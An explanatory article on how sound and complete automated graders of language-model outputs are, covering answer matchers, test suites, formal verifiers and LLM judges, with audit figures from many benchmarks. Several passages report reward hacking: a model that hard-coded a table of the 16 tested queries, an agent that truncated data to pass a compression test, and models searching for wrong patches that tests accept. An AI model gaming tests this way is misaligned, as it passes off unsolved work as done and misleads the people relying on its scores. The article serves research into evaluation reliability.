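# Soundness and completeness of automated graders of model outputs

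## What soundness and completeness mean for a grader

An automated grader is a procedure that decides whether a language model's output is correct without a person reading it. Researchers depend on graders because models produce far more output than people can check. A benchmark may test dozens of models on thousands of questions, and a training run can produce millions of attempts. Because graders make mistakes, the resulting score or reward depends on the grader as well as the model.

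Much of the evidence about those mistakes comes from training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes several attempts at a problem, a grader marks each attempt right or wrong, and the mark is the reward. The training algorithm then makes rewarded attempts more likely, including any that the grader accepted by mistake.

Most grading of model outputs uses one of four kinds of grader. Rule-based answer matching extracts the final answer from an output and uses fixed code to compare it with a stored reference answer. Tests run the output, usually a program, on chosen inputs and check whether it behaves as expected. A formal verifier accepts an output only with a machine-checked proof that it meets a formal specification. An LLM judge is a second language model, prompted or trained to give a verdict, with or without a reference answer. The machine-learning author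 Sebastian Raschka chooses among them by the form of the answer. He uses direct comparison when a right answer has one canonical form, tests for code, and a judge with a rubric (a written list of criteria) when valid answers differ in content and wording.

### The two properties

A grader is a function that takes a task, an output and sometimes a reference, and returns accept or reject. The grader in *AutoVerifier* (2026) takes all three inputs. The one in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes only the instruction and the output, and returns "satisfied" or "not satisfied". Some graders instead return a score, which someone must choose a threshold to convert into accept or reject.

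*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines the two properties with sets. For a given task, let Y be the set of all correct outputs and Z the set of all outputs the grader accepts.

- The grader is **sound** for the task if Z ⊆ Y: everything it accepts is correct.
- The grader is **complete** for the task if Y ⊆ Z: it accepts everything that is correct.

A grader is sound without qualification only if it is sound for every task, so accepting one wrong output on one task makes it unsound. In an example from Wilf and colleagues, the task is to write a program that recognizes prime numbers, and the only test checks that the program returns "true" for the input 3. A program that returns "true" for 3 and "false" for every other number passes, even though it is incorrect. More tests would catch this program, but a finite list of tests leaves other inputs unchecked.

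Either property is easy to get alone. A grader that rejects every output is sound, because it never accepts a wrong one, and a grader that accepts every output is complete. Neither is useful, because its verdict doesn't depend on the output. Getting both at once is hard, and a grader that cannot reliably judge some outputs has to trade some soundness for completeness, or the reverse.

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies this trade-off for graders that learn to check reasoning step by step. If such a grader may never accept a wrong step, it must reject every step that might be wrong. The paper also constructs cases in which allowing one more false acceptance removes an arbitrarily large number of false rejections. It favors soundness, at least in fields like law and medicine, because a system that accepts a bad step goes on to build on it, whereas after a false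 rejection it can ask for another attempt.

The terms "soundness" and "completeness" are older than language models, and their definitions vary. They come partly from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker party of a claim. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory assumes the weaker party carries out every check exactly. Research on training a prover and a checker against each other often defines completeness more narrowly. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), soundness covers every possible output, while completeness covers only the correct outputs of one particular prover. A grader could meet that condition and still reject a correct answer that another model phrased differently.

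In *Grading the Graders*, Yin (2026) uses "completeness" in yet another sense, for a check that no solution of a problem is missing. Substituting a proposed root into an equation can confirm that it is a root, but not that there are no others.

Soundness can also be confusing because bug-finding tools and graders use "positive" differently. In course slides from the University of Washington, a positive is an alarm, a warning that the program might be wrong. A sound bug finder misses no bugs, so under that convention soundness means perfect recall. For a grader, a positive is an acceptance, so soundness means perfect precision. In both cases, a sound tool lets nothing bad through, which is why slides from the University of Maryland count a tool as trivially sound if it reports everything.

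### Error rates, precision and recall

Most graders are neither sound nor complete, and two rates measure how far they fall short. The false acceptance rate, α, is the share of wrong outputs that the grader accepts. The false rejection rate, β, is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. A sound grader has α = 0 and a complete one has β = 0. Many papers report precision and recall instead. Recall is the share of correct outputs that the grader accepts, which is 1 − β. Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are correct, which is not the same as 1 − α.

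An example with invented answers shows the difference. A model answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 right, so its true score is 30%. Two graders mark the same answers. The rule matcher's β of 0.14 is realistic because *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that rule matchers accepted only 86% of correct answers to mathematics problems on average. The other rates are made up.

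| | Rule matcher | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| False rejection rate β | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| False acceptance rate α | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Right answers accepted, of 300 | 258 | 294 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 700 | 7 | 56 |
| Reported score | 26.5% | 35.0% |
| Recall | 86% | 98% |
| Precision | 97.4% | 84.0% |

The matcher's score is 35 answers too low, but it misjudged 49 answers (42 right ones and 7 wrong ones). The judge's score is 50 answers too high, and it misjudged 62. We can't tell from either score how many verdicts were wrong, because the two kinds of error partly cancel. If p is the share of answers that are truly right, the reported score is (1 − β)p + α(1 − p). *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to compare judges, and anyone who knows α and β can solve it to estimate p.

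Precision depends on the answers as well as on the grader. As fractions of all answers, the grader accepts (1 − β)p that are right and α(1 − p) that are wrong, and precision is the first quantity divided by the sum of the two. Suppose the same judge marks a weaker model that gets only 100 of the 1,000 questions right. It accepts 98 right answers and 72 wrong ones, so its precision drops from 84% to 58%. For a strong model with 900 right answers, it accepts 882 right and 8 wrong, a precision of 99%. The judge's α and β are the same in each case, but a weaker model produces more wrong answers for it to accept.

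Collot and colleagues report a real case of this kind, in which judges looked for safety violations. Of 1,000 model responses, 83 contained a violation. One judge caught 63 of them and also flagged 133 of the 917 harmless responses. Its false alarm rate was about 15%, but only 32% of its flags were right, because harmless responses were eleven times as common as violations.

Readers can mistake a high reported precision for a low α. Huang and colleagues report precision above 99% for three widely used rule matchers. With a precision of exactly 99% and a recall of 86%, α is about 0.4% if 30% of the graded answers are right, but nearly 8% if 90% are right. A grader with an α of nearly 8% could do badly on a harder set of questions where most answers are wrong.

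### A guarantee and a measured rate

Soundness and completeness are claims about every possible output, whereas an error rate describes only one sample of questions, answered by particular models on one occasion. They are easy to confuse because a grader that made no false acceptances in a trial looks sound, even though it may accept wrong outputs that weren't in the sample.

A guarantee has to come from an argument about how the grader works, and it holds under stated assumptions. Wilf and colleagues use Verus, a formal verifier for Rust programs. If Verus accepts a program, no matter who or what wrote it, the program meets its formal specification on every permitted input. The guarantee covers only the specification as written, and it depends on the "trusted computing base", the software that does the checking, which users must assume has no relevant bugs.

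Measured rates don't generalize that far, however carefully someone measures them. In a good audit reported in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), human reviewers who were blind to the grader's decisions labeled 100 cases valid and 100 invalid. The grader accepted 2 of the invalid cases and rejected 2 of the valid ones, so α and β were both 2%. Sampling error alone makes each result compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 7%.

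The larger problem is that outputs change as new models appear, so an error rate measured on last year's models is weak evidence about this year's. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had fifteen language models judge one another's solutions without reference answers. On mathematics problems, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model, but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B, so its α rose from 0.32 to 0.83. The weak models' wrong solutions tended to contain contradictions or superficial errors, while the stronger models' tended to reason coherently from an early mistake, which is harder to spot. Rule matching has a similar problem with completeness. Huang and colleagues found that its recall fell as the models under test became more capable.

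A sample can also miss a grading error that is completely regular. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four rule matchers on answers that were off by one. One matcher allowed a relative difference of one part in ten thousand. It rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one it judged when the reference was 10,000 or more, so 10,001 passed for 10,000. A trial with only small reference answers would have found no false acceptances of this kind. Such a gap may do little harm in ordinary benchmarking if few models happen to miss by one. It does more harm in training, because a model that happens to make an accepted error it can repeat earns reward for repeating it.

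LLM judges currently have no argument behind them of the kind that supports Verus. *Trust but Verify* (2026) borrows the structure of interactive proofs but uses a language model as the checker, so it does not claim formal soundness or completeness. It tests only whether the answers the judge accepts are right more often than those it rejects. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard expert questions, this difference in accuracy nearly disappeared.

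### Where error enters

A wrong verdict can come from an error in the reference or specification, in the reading of the answer, or in the check itself. These errors need different fixes, and a guarantee usually covers only the check.

The reference or specification may fail to express the task, and then even a flawless comparison gives wrong verdicts. If a reference answer is wrong, the grader rejects the right answer and accepts the wrong one that matches. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite a finding that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a well-known set of programming tasks, are faulty. A reference answer can also leave out information the grader needs. For example, a bare answer of 1/3 doesn't specify whether the question wanted an exact value, so the grader can't determine whether 0.33 should count as a match. For formal specifications,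 the corresponding property is fidelity, meaning that the specification expresses what the people who posed the task meant. Yin adds that in systems built on language models, a model often writes the specification, and sometimes it is the same model being tested.

Misreading is another common source of error. Xin describes a rule matcher as a program that extracts a piece of text, normalizes it and compares it with the reference. Most of the failures Xin found occurred before the program did any mathematics. The four matchers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of reference answers that had been rewritten in mathematically identical forms. For one matcher, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures; it could accept an expression and reject the same expression with a period after it. Sometimes the grader reads the wrong input entirely. In one of Yin's case studies, a checker passed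 all 42 of its own unit tests, but the model it was meant to check had given it the wrong subproblems.

The remaining errors are in the check itself, such as the loose tolerance that accepts 10,001 or a judge that finds no error in a fallacious proof. Telling a bad check from a bad specification takes deliberate work. *ComBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad combinatorics, compares the original problem, the formal instructions and the checking code side by side. It sends a record back to one stage if the task definition is at fault and to another if only the code is.

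Some checks end without a verdict because the program crashes or runs out of time. One of Xin's matchers gave a verdict on only 87.3% of the equivalent rewrites and was right on every one it judged, so all of its apparent false rejections were failures to answer. Whoever runs the grader has to decide how to count these cases. Zhou and colleagues scored an unusable verdict as half an acceptance. Giving no reward for such a case in training in effect rejects the output, which raises β. Gupta and Joshi also note that a model able to alter its grader's files or environment can cause a wrong verdict even when the check has no flaw.

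## Matching an answer to a reference by rule

Rule-based matching suits questions whose answer is short enough to store, such as a number, a formula or a set of solutions. The grader extracts the final answer, normalizes it and compares it with the reference, ignoring the reasoning. Computer algebra can make the comparison sophisticated, but most matchers don't take the question as input, which limits any comparison rule they use.

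### From output to verdict

Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, a widely used open-source matcher for mathematics, follows all of these steps. To extract the answer, it searches the output with a list of text patterns, from the most specific answer format to the most general. If a pattern occurs several times, it tries the last occurrence first. It then normalizes the text, for example by repairing malformed LaTeX (the markup in which models usually write formulas), turning 10% into 0.1, and shortening 10 cm to 10. Finally, a parser converts the result into an expression in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra.

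Math-Verify starts with a strict comparison and then applies more permissive ones. It first checks whether the two strings are identical, then whether the expressions have the same structure, treating a + b and b + a as equal. For numbers, it checks equality to a set precision, so 0.333333 can match 1/3, and whether the difference between the two expressions simplifies to zero. It has separate rules for sets, intervals and matrices. Simpler matchers only compare strings.

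Suppose the reference is 1/2 and the model answers 0.5. A string matcher extracts the answer correctly but rejects it when comparing the two, because the characters differ. Math-Verify converts both to numbers and accepts the answer. Narrower rules are still in use. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses one to label answers to MATH, a set of competition problems. Its rule compares values numerically only if both are plain numerals, so it misses some equivalent forms.

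A normalizer that drops units reduces the reference "3 hours" and the answer "180 minutes" to 3 and 180, and no later step can recover the match. Dropping units can also make the grader accept a wrong answer, since "3 minutes" then matches "3 hours".

A normalizer that deletes the degree sign turns 0.5π and 90° into 1.5708 and 90, so the two equal angles don't match. Converting degrees to radians would fix this case, but a model may write just "90". Then only the question can show that the number is an angle. Huang and colleagues found that a matcher rejected 45° as a match for π/4 on a question that asked for an angle.

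Rule-based graders miss many right answers because they fail to extract them from the model's output. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, used to require each answer in the sentence "Final answer is X. I hope it is correct." Models that phrased it differently got no credit. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that when Hugging Face re-graded all 3,751 submitted models on 1,324 hard mathematics problems, the average model got credit for 61 more problems, a gain of 4.66 percentage points. Scores for DeepSeek models almost tripled, because these models usually put their answers in a LaTeX box that the old grader couldn't read.

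A parser can also misread an answer without raising an error. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes one that dropped the exponent when it read a². A grader using that parser would reject a correct answer if the reference kept its exponent. If the reference went through the same parser, the grader would accept a³ when the correct answer was a².

### How often matchers reject right answers

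To measure these losses, Huang and colleagues drew 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics training sets and collected two answers to each question, for 8,000 answers in all. GPT-4o labeled each answer by comparing it with the reference. Its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000 examples. The table gives the recall of three matchers on answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, one of the stronger models in the study. The last row comes from a separate test on general science questions.

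| Question set | Verl (string matching) | Qwen-Math | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 92% | 95% | 95% |
| DeepScaleR | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| ORZ-Math | 89% | 94% | 95% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 78% | 86% | 88% |
| WebInstruct-Verified (general science) | 35% | 58% | 47% |

The average recall of 86% that the paper emphasizes is for the string matcher. The other two matchers, which parse LaTeX, average 92% and 93% on mathematics. Parsing therefore recovers about half of the correct answers that string matching rejects, but it doesn't solve the problem for science questions, whose answers are more varied and less structured. Precision was about 99% or higher on the mathematics sets and at least 98% on science.

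As mentioned earlier, recall fell for stronger answering models, averaging 92% for the two strongest. Huang and colleagues attribute this drop to hard questions that only strong models solve and whose answers are harder to match.

In a larger audit, *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined answers that a matcher called Prime Verifier had rejected. A 7-billion-parameter model answered each of about 250,000 mathematics problems four times, and the matcher rejected about 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Two language models then compared each of these with the reference, and the researchers counted an answer as right only if both models accepted it. By that standard, 87,000 of the rejected answers, or 38.5%, were right. A manual check of 200 of these 87,000 found one mistake.

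The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, whereas the false rejection rate β is a share of the correct ones. The published figures still give a rough lower bound on β. Four answers to each of 250,000 problems make a million, of which the matcher could have accepted at most about 774,000. If all the accepted answers were correct, β was about 10%, and if some were wrong, it was higher. This is in line with the rates Huang and colleagues found on mathematics.

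The most common cause of false rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference. For example, a model wrote "odd" where the reference was "Any odd number of participants". Formatting was the second most common cause and notation the third. A complete matcher would have to handle many conventions. For instance, 2:1 and 2/1 can be the same ratio, 3,14 means 3.14 in some countries, and the order of a list sometimes matters. A few categories are debatable. Xu and colleagues count 1.3% for 1.27% and 85.71 for 600/7 as false rejections, but whether those answers are right depends on the precision the question required.

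Rejections also tend to cluster on particular questions. In the TinyV data, 42% of the problems with at least one rejected answer had at least one that was wrongly rejected. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a matcher's failures on eight attempts at the same question had a correlation of 0.53, though the question's difficulty may explain part of that. If the reference is in an awkward form, the matcher may reject every right answer, and asking the model to try again won't help.

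Xin's audit needs no labels. It rewrites a reference answer in a way that cannot change its meaning and has the matcher compare the rewrite with the original, so every rejection is an error. With 43 kinds of rewrite and 4,990 reference answers, it produced 307,420 verdicts. The acceptance rates mentioned earlier came from this test. Math-Verify had the lowest, 53.8%, when set to read only plain expressions, and a simple string normalizer from the DeepSeek-Math project had the highest, 95.2%. Math-Verify's plain-expression and LaTeX settings disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs, so a benchmark score can depend heavily on a setting that papers seldom report.

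These rates are a poor guide to which matcher is best. Xin scored each matcher only on the forms it is meant to handle, which for the string normalizer excludes sets and unreduced fractions. The normalizer rejected every rewrite of those two kinds, and counting them would lower its acceptance rate from 95.2% to about 87%. The 53.8% is also a pessimistic figure for Math-Verify, because Hugging Face recommends using the plain and LaTeX settings together on model outputs. The audit does not estimate how often real models write answers in the rewritten forms.

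### How wrong answers get through

In the study by Huang and colleagues, the 99% precision measures agreement with the reference rather than soundness. GPT-4o judged whether an answer matched the stored one, so an answer that matched a wrong reference counted as correct. The figure shows that the matchers rarely mistake two different answers for the same one, but it doesn't measure whether the references are right.

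If the reference and the extraction are right, plain string equality almost never accepts a wrong answer. Each rule that makes a matcher more complete ignores some difference between the answer and the reference, and causes a false acceptance whenever that difference matters. Suppose a model has to factor x² − 1 and returns x² − 1, while the reference is (x − 1)(x + 1). A matcher that uses symbolic algebra to check whether the two expressions are equal accepts the unfactored answer.

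Hugging Face deliberately blocks a similar shortcut in Math-Verify. If a task is to solve an inequality and the reference is an interval, Math-Verify by default rejects an answer written as an inequality, because a model in training could otherwise earn reward by repeating the question. A matcher without access to the question can't distinguish a solved inequality from a copied one, so this rule reduces completeness by rejecting correct answers too. For example, k < −5 is correct when the reference is (−∞, −5), and Xu and colleagues list this pair among their false rejections.

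Numeric tolerance has the same problem. With a relative tolerance t, a matcher accepts answer a for reference r if |a − r| ≤ t|r|. An answer that is off by one therefore passes once |r| reaches 1/t, which is why the rule Xin tested, with t = 0.0001, failed for references of 10,000 and above. It accepted 16% of the off-by-one answers it graded, and the other three configurations accepted none. A sensible fix is to require exact equality for integers and keep the tolerance for decimals.

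One published grading script is looser still. It rounds any number below 1 to two significant figures before comparing, so it accepts 0.126 when the reference is 0.134. The rule also covers all negative numbers, so −5,049 is accepted when the reference is −5,000. To allow for percentages, the script also accepts answers 100 times too large or too small.

Matching checks only the final answer, so it also accepts a lucky guess or a right answer reached by wrong reasoning. The effect of guessing is easiest to calculate for multiple choice. If a model knows the answers to a share s of the questions and guesses evenly among k options on the rest, its expected score is s + (1 − s)/k. A model that knows 60% of the answers scores 70% on average with four options and 64% with ten. A guess is much less likely to be right when the answer is a long formula, but it can still succeed if there are only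 a few plausible answers, such as 0, 1 and 2.

Some systems check a proposed answer by substituting it back into the problem instead of comparing it with a stored reference. Yin gives an example in which the complete answer was the set {0, 2} and the system proposed only 2. The answer passed because 2 satisfied the condition. Substitution tests only proposed values, so it can't detect a missing one. Solving the problem symbolically and comparing the full solution set with the proposed one exposes the missing 0, but this works only for problems that the solver can solve completely.

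### Wrong and incomplete answer keys

A stored reference can be incomplete in the same way. If the key for Yin's problem contained only 2, a matcher would accept that incomplete answer and reject the complete one, {0, 2}.

Audits have found faulty answer keys in several current benchmarks. Of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, *HLE-Verified* (2026) passed 668 without changes, revised and then verified 1,143, and marked 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised benchmark, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the problem or the answer had been faulty. Some of that gain probably came from clearer questions rather than corrected answers, so it doesn't directly measure how many keys were wrong.

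People who write hard questions can get their own answers wrong. For *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), contributors wrote questions that at most three of five models answered correctly, and wrote out a solution to each. In several cases, writing the solution exposed a mistake in the original question, and the contributors corrected the answer. Many also revised questions, and sometimes answers, after reading the models' replies.

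Easier benchmarks have errors too. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) examined nine widely used benchmarks and found answer keys that treated percentage growth and depreciation as linear. In two of the benchmarks, GSM8K and the high-school mathematics part of MMLU, it found invalid questions that an earlier systematic revision had missed.

When a program computes the answer key, one bug can corrupt many answers. RuleArena Tax tests whether models can apply tax rules, including one that keeps a certain line of the form from falling below zero. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) found that the program behind the key left this rule out. Adding the rule and changing nothing else altered 27 of the 300 reference answers. On those questions, a model that followed the instructions correctly would have been marked wrong.

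Most such evidence concerns right answers that graders rejected, partly because of how audits choose their cases. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had experts re-examine apparent model errors and attribute each to the model, the grader or the benchmark. The TinyV audit likewise covered only rejected answers. Such audits can raise a model's score but not lower it. To find wrong answers that match a wrong key, auditors must also review accepted answers. Such matches may be rare when the model and the people who wrote the key make different mistakes, but more common when the model makes the same mistake or has memorized the key.

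### Restricting the form of the answer

Benchmark designers can avoid many matching problems by limiting how a model may answer, for example to a single integer, a boxed expression or a letter. A correct answer can then be written in fewer ways, so the matcher is less likely to miss it. FrontierMath, a set of 350 original mathematics problems written by experts, has models submit their answers as Python, according to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026), so the grader doesn't have to interpret LaTeX or prose.

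The restriction requires the model to follow the format as well as solve the problem. Epoch AI, the research group that evaluates models on FrontierMath, gives a model no points if it fails to submit an answer, according to the instructions in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. That is reasonable if everyone knows the rule, but a low score may reflect a missed submission rather than bad mathematics.

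Multiple-choice answers are the easiest to compare by rule, because two letters are either the same or different, but extracting the letter from the output can still fail. Hugging Face warns that a search for A, B, C or D often picks up a stray letter elsewhere in the text, and the English article "A" is a likely example.

A bigger problem is that the options help the model. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) removed the options from mathematics and engineering questions in the benchmark SuperGPQA. Reported scores fell from 69.1% to 62.9% for OpenAI's o3 and from 69.3% to 55.6% for Qwen3-235B. In one example, Qwen3-235B had worked backward from the options to the right choice. Without them, it made a false assumption and answered incorrectly.

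The size of the drop is uncertain. The paper gives the same two lower scores for its whole benchmark, PrincipiaBench, in which SuperGPQA is only one of four sources. Open answers are also harder to grade, and o3 graded them, so some of the drop could come from a change of grader. But one would expect a drop, since models can no longer guess among the options or work backward from them.

Questions whose answer is a matrix, a piecewise function or a sentence are hard to match by rule, so benchmark and training sets tend to omit them. Xu and colleagues found that models trained only on easily matched answers performed poorly on questions whose answers are hard to match. Aggarwal and colleagues collected 168 cases in which Math-Verify and o3 gave different verdicts on complex answers like these, and o3's verdict matched the human label in 94% of them. Developers can keep such questions by sending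 the answers that the matcher rejects to a language model.

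## Running the output against tests

Two correct programs can share almost no text, so comparing code with a reference solution is a poor way to tell whether it works. A grader can instead test the program by running it on chosen inputs, and accept it if every result matches the expected one. When a model acts as an agent, for example by updating customer accounts at a bank, the grader can check the final state of the database or the record of the agent's actions. Running the output avoids most of the notation problems of answer matching, and the remaining errors come mainly from the choice of what to check.

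### Three tests for a small function

One task in HumanEval is to write a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) show a ChatGPT solution that sorts these elements but then converts them to a Python set, which doesn't preserve order. The solution passed all of HumanEval's tests. The first three rows below come from those tests, and the fourth is a test the researchers added.

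| First list | Second list | Correct result | ChatGPT's function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 8 | (empty) | (empty) | (empty) |
| 5, 3, 2, 8 | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| 4, 3, 2, 8 | 3, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 6, 8, 1 | 6, 8, 1 | 1, 6, 8 | 8, 1, 6 |

The second and third results are sorted only because of how Python happens to store those particular numbers.

The fourth test catches this program, but, as with the prime-number example earlier, other wrong programs can still pass. A program can store the tested inputs with their expected results and return wrong results for everything else. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) describes a model that tried to pass a task's tests without solving the task. It wrote a "query rewriter" that was just a table of the 16 tested queries. Tests can be sound only if they cover every permitted input. That is feasible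 for a function that takes a single byte, which has 256 possible values, but for a function that takes arbitrary lists, soundness requires a proof about all inputs.

A test can also make the grader incomplete. Suppose someone adds a fifth test that calls a helper function, `shared_items`, that isn't in the task description. A correct program without that function now fails.

Adding a test can only turn acceptances into rejections. If every correct program passes the new test, α may fall and β stays the same. If the test requires something the task did not specify, β can rise. Adding a comparison rule to an answer matcher has the opposite effect, making it accept more answers.

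### Wrong programs that pass

Liu, Xia and colleagues built EvalPlus, a tool that generates extra tests, to find out how many wrong programs HumanEval was accepting. ChatGPT proposes some inputs, a program makes many variations of them, and a reference solution supplies the expected results. EvalPlus raised the average number of tests per task from 9.6 to 764.1. Across 26 models, the largest relative drop in pass rate ranged from 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts a model had at each task. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. Phind-CodeLlama, an open model, scored slightly below ChatGPT on the original tests (71.3% against 73.2%) but above it on the extended ones (67.1% against 63.4%).

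Since the reference solution supplies the expected results, any bug in it becomes a bug in the tests. One of HumanEval's faulty references, a function that checks dates, lacked a pair of parentheses and treated December 31 as invalid. The researchers therefore rewrote all 164 reference solutions before using them.

Researchers still use the extended tests, for instance in *CodeChat-Eval* (2026), but those tests are also sometimes wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of programs that passed the original tests for MBPP, another set of short programming tasks, but failed the extended ones. On inspection, only about half were wrong.

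Tests for larger tasks leave more behavior unchecked. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 4,487 attempts by coding agents that had passed the tests of five benchmarks. For each attempt, a language model listed the task's requirements, looked for ones the code might violate, and wrote new tests for them. A new test counted against the attempt only if the reference solution passed it, the agent's code failed it, and a second model judged that the task required the tested behavior. By this standard, 1,545 of the attempts (34.4%) were wrong. In one task, the existing tests checked only that compressed data was smaller than a baseline, and the agent passed by cutting off the end of the data, which made it unreadable.

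The 34.4% is the share of accepted attempts that were wrong, so precision is about 66%. If the audit found every wrong verdict, 5,920 of the 8,862 attempts were wrong. The tests accepted 1,545 of these, which gives an estimate for α of about 26%.

Rajan found a far lower error rate on DeepSWE, one of the same benchmarks. Of 1,344 passing patches (proposed code changes) from five leading models, Rajan confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong, whereas Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of the passing attempts they examined on that benchmark. The two audits used different models and attempts, but their rules for confirming an error probably matter more. In Rajan's sample, 542 patches (40%) behaved differently from the reference on something the instructions stated. Most of these were excluded after language models reviewed whether the difference was a real error. Rajan calls the 0.9% a lower bound.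 The true rate depends heavily on how strictly one reads the task, which running more tests cannot settle.

Rajan also measured how many tasks accept at least one wrong patch when a model is deliberately looking for one. On 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4 found such a patch for 22.4% and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 57.8%. The first version of the audit reported 28.6% for Claude Sonnet 4, which Gupta and Joshi quote as 28.5%. Rajan corrected it after finding that three of the 14 tasks originally counted had accepted only the genuine fix.

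The corrected rates still count every patch that behaves differently from the reference, and some of those may be valid alternatives. Counting only differences on inputs described in the bug report gives rates of 8.2% and 21.8%. These rates also describe what the tests would accept rather than what models usually submit. Of 873 patches that agents wrote in ordinary attempts and that passed their tests, a model reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes.

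Graders that inspect output files have similar gaps. Rajan took the correct outputs of 40 scientific tasks, corrupted them in known ways and ran the graders on the results. Five graders accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it accepted tables whose other entries were not numbers.

### Correct programs that fail

SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented case of tests that reject correct work. Each task comes from a GitHub bug report and the change developers made to fix the bug. The model sees the report and the code but not the tests. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, the model's patch must pass two sets of tests. One set fails on the original code and passes once the bug is fixed. The other passes both before and after the fix, and checks whether the patch broke anything else.

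OpenAI created this version in 2024 because the tests in the original SWE-bench were often too specific. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks and kept 500. Many bad tests survived the review. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that the model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

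- In 35.5%, the tests enforced details of the implementation. One test file imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the bug report never mentions, so many valid fixes failed before a single test ran.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered functionality that the task didn't describe. One came from a code change that fixed three bugs, but the task described only one of them.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

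The engineers looked only at tasks that a strong model kept failing, where false rejections are most likely, so 59.4% is too high for the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500.

A model can pass an unfair test if it has memorized the original fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from a later release of the software. Every leading model OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or details of the task description for some tasks. A high score on the benchmark therefore partly reflects what was in a model's training data.

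OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and advised other developers to do the same. Researchers still use the benchmark to study graders, as Rajan and Yao and colleagues did. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew that advice later in the year in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict and others too weak. Human reviewers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks, more than twice the share that an automated review found.

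*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired many of these tasks and discarded others, leaving 642. Rajan attacked a sample of 100 of them, and the tests for 23 accepted a wrong patch.

Some repairs change the task statement instead of the tests. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 tasks in SWE-Gym, a training set for coding agents. When a test looked too strict, a model wrote a patch that followed the task statement but differed from the reference in the suspect detail. If the tests rejected that patch, the usual repair was to add the missing requirement to the task statement. This shrinks the set of correct outputs to fit what the tests accept. The repair is difficult because the new text must not give away the solution, and only 184 of 588 attempts succeeded.

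### Tests that language models write

Writing good tests is slow, so developers increasingly give the job to language models. Rajan had a model write tests to block the wrong patches found in the audit. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference patch, so using them would have caused false rejections. Causes of the failures included a wrong import path and an assertion that stated the opposite of the function's documented behavior.

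In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this ability on a larger scale. They gave 19 models the instructions and environments for 222 agent tasks and had them write a grader for each task. They ran the graders on 1,566 positive cases, which a grader should accept, and 3,427 negative ones. The positive cases included solutions that reach the goal by another route, and the negative cases included deliberate attacks on the grader.

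Every model's graders were better at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting right ones. Averaged over tasks, they accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of correct solutions and rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of wrong ones. They did best when they only had to check which functions an agent had called, accepting 79.2% of correct solutions on average, compared with 40.2% for code and 27.7% for tasks judged by the agent's interactions or the final state of the environment.

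In the records of nine models, 88% to 96% of false rejections came from graders that rejected every case they graded for their task. These graders also inflate the rejection rate for wrong solutions. In a banking task, one grader's list of permitted actions left out a harmless lookup. The grader rejected all nine correct solutions because each used that lookup.

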